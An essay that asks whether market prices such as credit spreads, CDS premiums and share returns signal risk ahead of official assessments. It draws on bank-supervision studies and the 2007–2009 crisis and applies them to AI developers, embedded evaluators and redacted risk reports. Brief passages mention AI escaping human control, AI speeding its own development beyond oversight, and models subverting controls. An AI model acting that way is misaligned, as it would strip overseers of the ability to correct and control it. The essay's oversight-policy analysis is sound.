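# Can market prices reveal AI risk that official assurances hide?

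## What a market price can and cannot say about risk

A market price is partly a forecast backed by money. A lender who buys a company's bond expects the company to repay, and demands a higher interest rate when repayment looks more doubtful. Bank supervisors already watch such prices for signs that a bank is in trouble, and the same idea can apply to artificial intelligence. Companies that develop AI, or that build the data centers it runs on, sell shares, borrow money and buy insurance. Their investors, lenders and insurers lose money if they misjudge the danger, so the prices in these deals might reflect risks that official statements leave out or play down.

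A price signal is a change in a price, or in the terms lenders or insurers offer, that lets an outsider infer a change in risk. An official assessment is a judgment of risk by a body with standing to give it, such as a bank supervisor, a credit rating agency, a government institute or an AI developer reporting on its own models. An official assurance is an official assessment that is comforting.

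How much a market price can reveal about "AI risk" depends largely on which risk is meant. The term can mean that a data-center builder fails to repay its loans, that a developer loses a ruinous lawsuit, that an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, or that AI systems escape human control. A bond price can be quite informative about the risk of unpaid loans but close to useless for judging the risk of human extinction.

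### Who makes the official assessments

Banking has four main measures of risk other than market prices. Examiners, who are usually government employees, inspect a bank's loans and management; in the United States they grade the bank from 1 (soundest) to 5 (close to failure) and keep the grade confidential. A regulatory capital ratio compares a bank's capital (the money, mostly from shareholders, available to absorb losses) with its assets, usually giving riskier assets more weight. A stress test estimates how much capital would remain after a hypothetical recession or market crash. Credit ratings are letter grades that private agencies such as Moody's give to a borrower's debt.

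Furlong and Williams, two Federal Reserve officials, point out in their review *Financial Market Signals and Banking Supervision* that bank supervisors have confidential information and work full-time inside the very largest banks. That is a fair reason to doubt that investors would often spot a problem first. But supervisors also have reasons to keep quiet. A supervisor who publicly calls a bank weak may start a run on its deposits.

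Rating agencies have a clearer conflict of interest. Investors paid for ratings in the 1920s, but around the mid-1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose debt they rated, as Flannery recounts in *Credit default swap spreads as viable substitutes for credit ratings*. Regulators had meanwhile written ratings into their rules, so a borrower needed a good rating to reach certain investors, whether or not the rating was informative.

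AI has nothing as settled as this. Much of what the public knows about the risks of the most advanced models comes from their developers, whose published judgments can differ from their private ones, as a recent case shows. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued a risk report that partly covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Such a speed-up is a concern because AI that builds better AI could advance faster than people can oversee it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

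The gap is small and need not involve any dishonesty, though it was right at the company's early warning threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had read the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

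Governments have a limited ability to test models themselves. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, the best-known body doing this, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. That goodwill seemed in doubt in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists the lack of statutory access and of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British policy. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026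 but had not published it when CBS News reported *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, two developers gave outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. It argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so trusted outsiders should see it and report their reasoned conclusions.

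Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on work begun in August, showed how much redaction can remove. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR was at least allowed to disclose the extent of the redactions, and by Brinsa's account it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

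OpenAI followed on November 16, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that exists only inside the company, but it may not publish any results about such models. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

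Apollo Research has more time, with six people due to spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to consulting than to public assurance.

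In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. For example, none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It is right about the standards. Anthropic had also acknowledged, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it, or who should fund them.

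These arrangements are a real improvement on a developer assessing its own work, but the public still cannot check most of the evidence behind the verdicts. That makes a second opinion from someone with money at stake attractive.

### How a price gathers what traders know

Suppose a fund manager hears that a builder of data centers has stopped paying its contractors, and sells the builder's bonds. To find buyers, the manager has to accept a lower price. The promised payments have not changed, so anyone who buys at that price gets a higher yield. Other investors notice and wonder what the seller knows. Some sell as well, others decide the fear is overdone and buy, and trading continues until neither side wants to push the price further. No one has to publish a finding or get a company's permission to publish one. Investors who keep getting it wrong lose money and so have less influence on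 later prices.

A market price can reflect only what some trader knows or guesses. The redactions that keep METR's evidence from the public also keep it from bondholders, and employees who know more can face prosecution if they trade on it. So any advantage the market has over official assessors of AI probably comes from investors' motives rather than their access to information, since they gain nothing by being reassuring about a bond they are thinking of buying.

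Furlong and Williams addressed a similar objection about banks and thought it demanded too much. They argued that market information can be useful even when it does not reveal a problem before examiners find it. It can confirm what examiners suspect. It can also show trouble that the market itself is causing, since a bank whose lenders are nervous may be unable to borrow. And it can help where examiners have little advantage over the market, as in the securities and insurance businesses that a banking group owns. This last use applies best to AI, where a government institute has no right of entry.

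Lenders and shareholders also respond differently to risk. A lender earns no more than the promised interest but can lose much of the loan, so lenders, like supervisors, care mostly about the downside. Shareholders keep the gains from a gamble that pays off, so if somebody else absorbs part of the losses, a company's share price can rise as the company becomes more dangerous. Furlong and Williams call this a "perverse" signal, but they report that in practice bank share prices have tended to move the right way when risk changed. Shares also trade in a far deeper market than subordinated debt, whose holders are among the last lenders to be repaid. At the end of 1998, the shares of American banking companies in one large database were worth $907 billion, against about $103 billion of subordinated debt.

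### From a spread to a probability of default

The most direct price of a borrower's risk is the credit spread, the extra yearly interest the borrower pays compared with a safe borrower, usually a government. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A company that borrows at 5.2% when the government pays 4% has a spread of 120 basis points.

A credit default swap, or CDS, isolates the same risk in a contract. The buyer pays a regular premium, also called a spread, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. Flannery compares the premium to an insurance premium, although the buyer generally doesn't have to own any of the borrower's debt. Flannery found that CDS spreads for fifteen large financial institutions between 2006 and 2009 reflected news about as fast as share prices did and well before credit ratings. But the spreads gave no sign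 of the risks building up before 2007.

A spread converts into a rough probability with one line of arithmetic. Take a seller who covers $10 million of a company's debt for 120 basis points, and so collects $120,000 a year. Lenders to a bankrupt company usually get something back. If they recover 40%, a default costs the seller the other 60%, or $6 million. The seller breaks even, on average, when the yearly chance of default multiplied by $6 million equals $120,000. In general:

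yearly default probability ≈ spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

Here that is 1.2% ÷ 0.6, or 2% a year. Over five years the chance of default is slightly less than 10%, because a company can default only once. If the 2% rate is constant, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 5), or about 9.5%.

The implied chance of default depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate. The same 120-basis-point spread implies a 1.5% chance of default a year if lenders would recover 20% of what they are owed, and 3% if they would recover 60%. Nobody can be very sure how much lenders would recover from a company whose main assets are specialized chips that lose value quickly.

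A larger problem is that the calculation assumes sellers are content to break even. Sellers charge more than the average loss because companies tend to default together in recessions, when the sellers' other investments are also losing money. If the true chance of default is 1% a year and recovery is 40%, the average loss justifies a spread of 60 basis points. If sellers want another 60 for bearing the risk, the market spread is 120, and the formula converts all of it into a default probability of 2%, twice the true figure.

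Economists call the formula's result a risk-neutral probability, meaning the probability that a price would imply if investors wanted no reward for bearing risk. It is usually higher than the true chance of a loss. Spreads also move for reasons that have little to do with default, such as how easily a holder could resell the bond. And they can understate how risky a firm's business is, because investors will accept a low spread if they expect a government to rescue the firm.

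Changes in a company's spread are more useful than its level, though they can mislead too. When every company's spread rises in the same week, investors may have become more nervous in general. A company whose spread doubles while its competitors' spreads stay the same is much more likely to have a problem of its own.

### Losses that never reach a price

Market prices reflect what investors themselves might lose, and the law caps that amount. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Lenders can lose no more than they lent, and an insurer's loss normally stops at the policy limit. If a company with $50 billion of assets causes an accident, its investors lose about as much from $100 billion of damage as from $10 trillion, so its bond price cannot reflect the difference.

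External harm is damage to people who do not own, lend to or insure the company. It can cost the company's investors money if victims sue and win, if a government fines the company or shuts down its product, or if customers leave. If none of these happens, even a perfectly informed bondholder has no financial reason to care about the harm.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose investors all believe a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and a 10% chance of being bankrupted by courts or regulators if it does. The yearly chance of default from this source is then 0.1%. If creditors would recover 40% of what they are owed, this risk adds 6 basis points to the developer's credit spread. An outsider would be unlikely to notice that among the spread's ordinary movements, even though a 1% yearly chance of disaster would alarm almost anyone.

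Legal scholars have a name for the underlying difficulty. A party is "judgment-proof" when it could never pay what a court might order, and the threat of a lawsuit then does little to restrain it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the worst AI risks are an extreme case, because after such a catastrophe there may be few parties, or none, that anyone could hold to account. Governments are no exception if the catastrophe is existential. (Nor could anybody collect on a bet that humanity will die out.)

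Trout proposes creating a price for a kind of loss that ordinary market prices don't cover. A government would charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run and set the fee using a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Because developers have an incentive to understate the risk, the survey would pay respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Under certain conditions, honest answers then earn the most. Whether the method would work at this scale is an open question, and Trout calls for more tests.

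### The tests for each case

A market price leads an official assessment if it moves before the assessment changes, and lags if it moves after. The same price can lag a private assessment and lead a public one. For example, examiners may privately downgrade a bank a month before its share price falls, while the public hears of the trouble only when the bank fails. In that case, the public could have learned something from the price, but the examiners could not.

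A price that moves before trouble is still of little use if it gives warnings all the time. A more sensitive warning rule misses fewer crises but raises more false alarms, and when failures are rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber the correct warnings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 banks will fail this year, and a rule flags 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the healthy banks. It produces 108 warnings, of which 99 are false. Histories of famous collapses are a poor guide to how common false alarms are, because they leave out the times when spreads jumped and nothing happened.

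The remaining test is whether the risk would change what the instrument pays. A bank's failure plainly would change what its bond pays, but for AI risks the answer varies by contract. A data-center builder's bond pays less if demand for computing collapses, but it may pay in full even if someone uses the models running in those buildings to do terrible harm. This test also matters more for AI than for banks. Banks have failed often enough for researchers to compare prices with outcomes, but there is no such record for the gravest AI risks, so one can only read the contract and ask who would lose money, how much, and when.

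## Bank examiners and investors compared in the United States around 1990

Bank supervisors keep their grades confidential, so outsiders can rarely check whether investors noticed a troubled bank first. Berger, Davies and Flannery (1998) had the confidential grades of large American bank holding companies (parent companies that own one or more banks). In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, they compared those grades with bond ratings and stock market data for 1989 to 1992, a period that included a recession and a great deal of trouble in American banking.

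### Three views of the same companies

Berger and colleagues measured the supervisors' view by the Federal Reserve's grade for each company, then called a BOPEC rating, which ran from 1 (best) to 5. They measured the bond market's view by the ratings that private agencies gave the companies' bonds. They measured shareholders' views by changes in large shareholdings and by abnormal returns, according to *Forecasting Bank Supervisory Ratings using Securities Market Information* (Krainer and Lopez, 2003). An abnormal return is the part of a share's gain or loss that the wider market does not explain. If a bank's shares usually move in step with the market but fall 12% in a month when the market falls 5%, the abnormal return is −7%.

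Of these measures, only the stock market ones come from people trading with money at stake. A bond rating is a private agency's opinion, so the "bond market" half of the comparison measures supervisors against other professional assessors rather than against prices.

To see whose view led, the researchers tested for what economists call Granger causality, as Krainer and Lopez, in *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?*, explain. Despite its name, the test is about forecasting. In its simplest form it fits an equation like this one:

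next grade = a + b × (last grade) + c × (last abnormal return) + error

If c reliably differs from zero, the share price contained information about the next grade that the old grade did not. Swapping the grade and the return tests whether the old grade helps predict the next return. Both tests may find a predictive link, or only one, or neither.

A separate test measured accuracy by how well each assessment predicted later changes in a company's performance, such as its earnings or its nonperforming loans (roughly, loans on which borrowers have stopped paying).

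Supervisors' past grades helped predict bond ratings, and past bond ratings helped predict supervisors' grades. The grades were much less closely related to stock market measures, which were of very little use in forecasting them. Berger and colleagues judged supervisors' assessments "much less accurate overall" than those of either the bond or the stock market in predicting later performance, and the grades added little to forecasts that already included the market assessments.

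The 1998 paper suggested that supervisors "may be more accurate when inspections are recent." The published version, by Berger and colleagues (2000), states more firmly that supervisors generally did worse than both markets except when their assessment came from a recent on-site visit. The safest reading is that a recent visit removed the supervisors' disadvantage, but it is less clear whether it put them ahead.

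### Reasons to doubt the supervisors' low score

Supervisors act on their grades, which makes the grades hard to score as forecasts. Curry, Elmer and Fissel write in *Regulator Use of Market Data to Improve the Identification of Bank Financial Health* that a downgrade to 3 normally comes with a confidential agreement on what the bank must change. The bank might have to raise new capital or stop making certain loans. If it complies and recovers, the low grade looks like a bad forecast even though it served its purpose.

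Inspections can also bias the comparison in the supervisors' favor. Curry and colleagues cite evidence that banks write off more bad loans, and set aside more money for losses, around the time of an examination. So a bank's reported earnings may fall soon after a harsh grade partly because the examiners made it report losses it had been hiding. That could explain some of the apparent accuracy of recent inspections, although exposing hidden losses is still useful.

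The study also covered unusual years. Krainer and Lopez found in *Do Supervisory Rating Standards Change Over Time?* that examiners seem to have graded banks more strictly from 1989 to 1992 than in the recovery that followed. A grade that drops because standards have tightened can be a poor guide to how the bank will do next.

An examiner's grade combines what examiners learned in private with what anyone could read in the bank's accounts, and economists are still trying to separate the two. *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main obstacles to measuring what supervision adds, because researchers cannot observe the raw information that examiners collect.

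### Share prices before a downgrade

Other researchers asked a narrower question: did a bank's shares fall before examiners marked it down? Their answers conflict.

In 1991 Simons and Cross, who worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and for the regulator of national banks, studied 22 holding companies whose main bank had dropped to a grade of 4 or 5 between 1981 and 1987. They used one year of weekly share returns to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then compared actual with expected returns over the year before the bad examination. By the week of the examination, the shares had fallen short of expected returns by about 9% on average, but the results were so scattered that chance could easily explain the shortfall. Twelve companies had consistently lower returns than expected. The other ten generally had better returns than expected, so an investor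 watching their shares would have had no warning. A comparison group of 15 healthy banks also split about evenly.

Simons and Cross then searched the index of *The Wall Street Journal* for news about the 12 companies whose shares had done badly, and found surprisingly little about problem loans. They also checked whether directors and managers had been selling their shares. At six of the 12, insiders were clearly buying, and only one of the few clear sellers was an officer of the company. Simons and Cross concluded that even the managers had not grasped how bad their loans were. That is plausible, though managers sometimes buy shares to look confident.

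An earlier study by Pettway had reached the opposite conclusion. In a small sample of large failed banks, share returns signaled trouble 38 weeks before regulators began the examinations that put the banks on their problem list. But Pettway estimated normal returns from an index of healthy banks. Simons and Cross objected that weak banks' shares may behave differently from healthy banks' shares, so poor returns need not mean that investors had changed their minds about the banks.

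Berger and Davies (1998), in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, found something between the two. They distinguished three things that investors might learn from an examination: whether the bank's books are honest, how regulators will treat it, and private facts about its condition. According to Curry and colleagues' summary, share prices tended to rise before upgrades but to fall only after downgrades. An obvious explanation is that managers publicize good news and withhold bad news until an examiner forces them to disclose it. The grades were secret, but investors probably learned the news from the bank's next quarterly accounts, according to an earlier version of the paper (Berger and Davies, 1994).

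Bond investors seem to have learned late too. Krainer and Lopez cite work by DeYoung and colleagues in which the private information in examiners' ratings affected bond spreads several months after the examiners assigned the ratings. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use prices as a warning, because prices would have to reflect bad news early.

The largest of these studies is more favorable to investors. Krainer and Lopez examined 813 inspections of publicly traded holding companies between 1990 and 1999, of which 139 ended in an upgrade and 85 in a downgrade. They followed abnormal returns from a year before each inspection ended until three months after. The fall in share prices was statistically detectable ten months before a downgrade and averaged 15% by the end of the period. Shares rose before upgrades, and the average abnormal return was close to zero when the grade stayed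 the same. Bonds showed the same pattern in a smaller sample. Spreads widened by about a percentage point before downgrades and narrowed by about three-quarters of a point before upgrades.

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Simons and Cross found an average shortfall of 9%, in the same direction as the later study's 15%, and with only 22 companies their test could easily have missed a real effect. But a clear average over 85 downgrades does not make the signal reliable for any one bank. The later study does not contradict the finding that ten of 22 troubled banks gave shareholders no visible warning.

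The timing of inspections also explains some of the lead that prices had over examiners' grades. Krainer and Lopez used only inspections that came at least a year after the previous one, to keep earlier inspections from affecting the results. Examiners in this sample had been away for a year or more, while investors had been trading the whole time. A ten-month lead is less impressive when examiners issue grades about once a year. Supervisors also read quarterly reports between visits and may have suspected trouble well before they formally changed a grade.

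### What share prices add to a supervisor's forecast

Supervisors already have a good deal of information between visits, so a more practical test is whether adding market prices improves their forecasts.

Krainer and Lopez built a statistical model that predicted a company's next grade from ten pieces of supervisory data, including its last grade, its main bank's grade, its problem loans and its capital. They then added share returns, bond yields or both to the model. To imitate real use, they fitted the model to four quarters of data, forecast the next quarter's grades, and repeated this through the 1990s.

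Market data improved the model's fit to past grades but barely improved its forecasts. With supervisory data alone, the model's downgrade predictions were right 69% of the time four quarters before an inspection, a strong result given that only 12% of inspections ended in a downgrade. One quarter before, they were right 90% of the time. Adding share prices lowered those figures to 56% and 82%, although it made upgrade predictions somewhat more accurate. Adding both share and bond data left overall accuracy nearly unchanged.

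That is a disappointing result, but the model with market data caught some downgrades that the original had missed. Four quarters ahead, it added 9% to the number of correct downgrade signals, with four false alarms for each extra correct signal. One quarter ahead, it added 37%, and the ratio reversed to four extra correct signals for each false alarm. Four false alarms for each correct signal are tolerable if the supervisor responds to a warning with a phone call or a closer look at the accounts, but they would be much harder to justify if each led to public action against a healthy bank.

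Gunther, Levonian and Moore (2001), in *Can the Stock Market Tell Bank Supervisors Anything They Don't Already Know?*, reached a similar result by another method. They used a commercial estimate, derived from share prices, of each company's chance of defaulting within a year. Across 914 inspections between 1996 and 2000, the estimate helped to predict the next grade even after allowing for past grades and quarterly accounts. Its contribution was statistically significant but small across all grades together, most of which had not changed since the previous inspection. Like Furlong and Williams, they think prices are worth using as long as they add information.

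### Why the examiners and the investors can both be right

Some of the conflict comes from how the studies judged accuracy. Both Krainer and Lopez, and Gunther and colleagues, measured how well prices predicted the examiners' next grade. Investors can at best match the examiners on that test, because it treats the examiners' grade as the right answer. Berger and colleagues judged all sides by the bank's later performance, so investors could outperform the examiners.

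Investors and examiners also care about different things. Suppose a bank with plenty of capital loses a safe, profitable line of business. Its shares fall sharply, but its chance of default hardly changes, so an examiner has no reason to lower its grade. Supervisors and rating agencies both worry mainly about default, which probably explains why their assessments were useful to each other and why share prices were so weakly related to the grades.

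Share prices may even be least useful for the banks that supervisors worry about most. Krainer and Lopez found that abnormal share returns were clearly linked to the next grade at companies far from default, but not reliably linked at those close to it. Bonds showed the opposite pattern. A given change in bond yields had almost three times as large an effect on the predicted grade among the fifth of companies nearest to default as among the rest. This makes sense, since bondholders have little to lose until default becomes a real possibility.

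But a difference in aims cannot explain why bond ratings predicted performance better than supervisors' grades did, since rating agencies and supervisors were both looking for default. A more likely reason is that the supervisors' information was older. On a visit, examiners can see which borrowers are behind on their payments and whether the bank has set aside enough for losses. Shareholders see almost none of this. But examiners lose most of their advantage once they leave. Curry and colleagues note that regulators receive a bank's quarterly figures only two or three weeks before the public does. If property prices collapse three months after a visit, investors can sell the same day, while the old grade may stand until the next inspection.

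Examiners could go a long time between visits to a bank. Simons and Cross cite a study in which the federal deposit insurer blamed the Texas banking crisis partly on infrequent examinations. A hiring freeze had cut the number of examiners in 1984 and 1985, just as more banks were getting into trouble.

Inside access seems to be very informative while it is recent and much less so a few months later. By 2003, the Federal Reserve had responded by replacing periodic visits to the largest and most complex banks with a continuous presence. The outside assessors now working at AI companies, some for only a few weeks, may face the same problem if the models change soon after they leave. Market prices are most useful between inspections, when no outsider has recently seen the private files.

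## Large banks before and during the crisis of 2007–2009

The crisis that began in 2007 tested how well market prices revealed risk at some of the world's largest banks. Many owned securities backed by "subprime" mortgages, home loans to Americans with weak credit histories. When those borrowers stopped paying, lenders struggled to tell which banks would bear the losses and grew reluctant to lend to any of them. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JP Morgan buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. On September 15 Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt without a rescue. Examiners' grades were still secret, so the public had to rely mainly on capital ratios and credit ratings for official assessments of the banks.

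### Capital ratios and share prices at 33 banks

The best evidence for market prices comes from *Capital Discipline* (2011) by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. Haldane divided 33 large international banks into two groups by how they fared in autumn 2008. Fifteen, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Royal Bank of Scotland, failed, needed government capital or sold themselves in distress. The other 18, including HSBC and JP Morgan, avoided all three.

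Regulators' main measure was the Tier 1 capital ratio, which divides a bank's best-quality capital by its risk-weighted assets. It did not distinguish the banks that later got into trouble from the rest. If anything, the banks that got into trouble had reported slightly higher ratios.

Haldane then tried three ratios based on the market value of a bank's shares:

- market-based capital ratio = market value of shares ÷ total assets
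- market-based leverage ratio = market value of shares ÷ total debt
- Tobin's Q = market value of shares ÷ book value of equity (the shareholders' stake as the bank's accounts record it)

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 billion of assets, $950 billion of debt and $50 billion of equity in its accounts. Its risk-weighted assets are $500 billion, so its Tier 1 ratio is 10%. Its shares are worth $75 billion, which is 7.5% of its assets, 7.9% of its debt and 1.5 times its book equity. If investors begin to doubt the bank's mortgages and the shares lose 40% of their value, these market ratios fall to 4.5%, 4.7% and 0.9, but the Tier 1 ratio stays at 10% until the bank records losses in its accounts.

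Haldane set a warning level for each ratio and counted the mistakes:

| Ratio | Warning level | False alarms | Missed crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital ratio | 8% | 50% | 43% |
| Market value of shares ÷ total assets | 5% | 21% | 5% |
| Market value of shares ÷ total debt | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Market value of shares ÷ book value of equity | 1.2 | 10% | 11% |

The false-alarm column gives the share of days on which a bank's ratio was below the warning level but no crisis hit that bank within a year. The last column gives the share of troubled banks whose ratio gave no warning between one year and one month before a crisis hit them. Haldane likened the Tier 1 ratio's record to a coin toss, while the market ratios cut both kinds of error by more than half. The troubled banks' average market-based capital ratio began to fall in April 2007, 17 months before Lehman failed.

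The Tier 1 ratio was a weak indicator partly because large banks helped calculate it. International rules known as Basel II let them use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and the ratio depended on those estimates. In 2009 the British regulator asked banks to assess the same hypothetical set of loans. Their estimates of the capital required differed by around 150% for loans to companies and by up to 280% for loans to governments.

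The error rates make the market ratios look better at predicting trouble than they would have been at the time, because Haldane chose the warning levels after the crisis to minimize errors at these same banks. Nobody in 2006 could have known that 5% was the right level. The Tier 1 ratio had the same advantage, so the comparison between the ratios is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. The sample is also small. With 15 troubled banks, one more miss adds almost seven percentage points to the missed-crisis rate. All 15 got into trouble in the same season for related reasons, so they are closer to one observation than to 15.

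It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from investors. The first two market ratios use unweighted totals for assets or debt, whereas the Tier 1 ratio uses risk-weighted assets, so some of their success may come from ignoring the risk weights. But Tobin's Q uses no measure of total assets, and its errors were about as low, so investors' judgment probably did add something.

A decline that started in April 2007 came well before Lehman's failure, but bad news about mortgages was already public. Min (2015) lists this news in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline*. Ownit, the eleventh-largest subprime lender, had collapsed in December 2006. In February 2007, HSBC announced that it was setting aside an additional $1.8 billion for losses. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy in April.

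### Northern Rock and its regulator

The timing is clearer at a single bank. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, grew quickly by borrowing in financial markets instead of relying on depositors. In September 2007 it suffered the first run on a British bank in 130 years. *Did the Market Signal Impending Problems at Northern Rock* (Hamalainen, Pop and colleagues, 2008) compares the lender with eight other large British banks, using the prices of shares, share options, subordinated debt and credit default swaps.

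Northern Rock's shares had done better than any other British bank's in 2006 and reached a record high on February 9, 2007. They then drifted down but gave no clear signal until June 27, when the bank warned that its profits would fall short because its borrowing costs were rising faster than its income from mortgages. The shares fell almost 10%. Over the following weeks trading volumes jumped, and the bank's estimated distance from default shrank much faster than its competitors'. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), became concerned enough to contact the bank on August 9, when credit markets seized up, six weeks after shareholders had reacted to the profit warning. The Bank of England's emergency loan became public on September 14.

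Bond investors did not anticipate Northern Rock's profit warning. Spreads on the bank's shorter-dated subordinated bonds had been narrowing until then, and they widened markedly only in August 2007. Credit default swaps on the British mortgage banks stopped trading for part of that summer, so outsiders had no swap prices when they would most have wanted them.

The shareholders' six-week lead looks less impressive given what the FSA already knew. On April 19 Northern Rock had told the FSA privately that it was £85.5 million short of its required capital, which the public did not learn until almost a year later. The regulator therefore had a warning ten weeks before the share price clearly showed trouble, but it did not routinely act on such warnings. Its own auditors later found that no team was responsible for identifying banks that differed from their peers, and that the FSA had cut back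 its work on banks' results and share prices in February 2007.

On June 29, two days after the profit warning, the FSA allowed Northern Rock to calculate its capital needs with its own models. This change lowered the bank's risk-weighted assets from about £33.9 billion to £18.9 billion. The bank looked much safer on paper, and it raised its dividend by 30%.

Investors also showed little foresight about other banks. On September 14 and the next trading day, shares in the two other mortgage banks fell heavily, but shares in the six biggest banks barely moved relative to the market. Three of the six (Royal Bank of Scotland, HBOS and Lloyds) are on Haldane's list of banks that got into trouble a year later.

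### Credit default swaps against credit ratings

Market prices could outperform credit ratings more easily than they could outperform a regulator with private information. Flannery, Houston and Partnoy found that large financial institutions' CDS spreads rose through 2007 and 2008 as bad news came out, while their credit ratings stayed relatively unchanged. They argued that spreads could replace ratings in regulation. During the crisis, an IMF (2008) column similarly said that markets for credit risk had given faster and more accurate warnings since July 2007 than many conventional economic indicators.

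The rating agency Fitch studied companies that had defaulted in some way, including six financial institutions, and converted their CDS spreads into default probabilities with a standard formula. According to CFO's *Do CDS Spreads Tell the Truth* (2011), Fitch found that spreads gave no advance signal for the financial institutions and were especially unreliable more than a year ahead. Fitch sells ratings, so it had an interest in finding fault with a rival product. Its result doesn't contradict Flannery's, though, because a spread can react to bad news within hours and still be far too low a year before a default if the bad news hasn't come out yet.

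For companies in general, spreads and ratings mostly agree. An earlier CFO article, from the summer of 2008, reported a Moody's estimate that ratings derived from market prices roughly matched agencies' ratings 80% of the time. It added that spreads often moved before a rating changed. This is evidence that prices lead ratings, but it is weaker evidence that they predict defaults, because a rating change is only a change in an agency's opinion.

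The same article treated the CDS spreads of two Icelandic banks, Kaupthing and Glitnir, as a false alarm that showed how noisy spreads could be. That July, their spreads had climbed 35% above the levels that Bear Stearns reached in the days before its rescue, but the panic subsided once the banks published their second-quarter earnings. Both banks collapsed in October.

### Low spreads while the risks built up

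Min's main argument concerns the years before July 2007, and it damages the case for prices. If lenders had noticed the growing danger, they should have charged risky banks more. But by Min's account, the usual signals, which were CDS spreads, yields on banks' senior and subordinated debt, and interbank lending rates, did not move. The FSA examined the CDS prices of 16 prominent American and European financial firms and found that they had implied risks at "historically low not historically high levels." Lee, Miller and Yeager, whom Min also cites, compared yields on banks' subordinated debt from 2002 to 2007 with measures such as bad loans, leverage and investment in real estate. They found that yields were lower at banks that performed well but no higher at banks that took more risk.

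Min argues that ignorance is not much of an excuse, because evidence of trouble was public from 2005. Home sales began to drop that year, and house prices followed in 2006. The subprime lenders that failed in the winter of 2006–2007 had close ties to firms such as Merrill Lynch, Lehman and Citigroup, which typically financed them and then bought their loans. The economist Robert Shiller had repeatedly said that house prices were too high to last. The hedge fund manager John Paulson started betting heavily against mortgage securities in early 2006, but too few investors shared his view to move the prices of bank debt.

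Some of this is hindsight. Min also cites the economist Dean Baker, who warned of a housing bubble in 2002, but an investor who bet against banks on that advice would have lost money for about five years. Forecasts of disaster are common during booms, and it's easy to pick out the correct ones afterwards. But investors could have seen, without forecasting the crash, that some banks could absorb only small losses. Lehman and Morgan Stanley reached leverage of about 40 to 1, at which a 2.5% fall in the value of a firm's assets wipes out its shareholders. Even investors who thought a housing crash unlikely should have wanted more than a record-low reward for lending to such firms.

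Bank lenders woke up in July 2007, after Moody's and Standard & Poor's had downgraded more than 1,000 securities linked to subprime mortgages. This complicates the story of quick markets and slow rating agencies. The agencies were slow to downgrade the banks themselves, but their mass downgrade of mortgage securities came before most of the reaction in bank debt. (The pricing of those securities is a story of its own, in which the agencies do not come out well.)

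Min and Haldane mostly looked at different prices, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether markets gave an early warning. Min's evidence comes from lenders and Haldane's from shareholders, who began to react about three months sooner. Northern Rock's shares also moved before its debt. This fits the earlier American finding that share prices are more informative while a bank is far from default, and debt prices are more informative when it is close.

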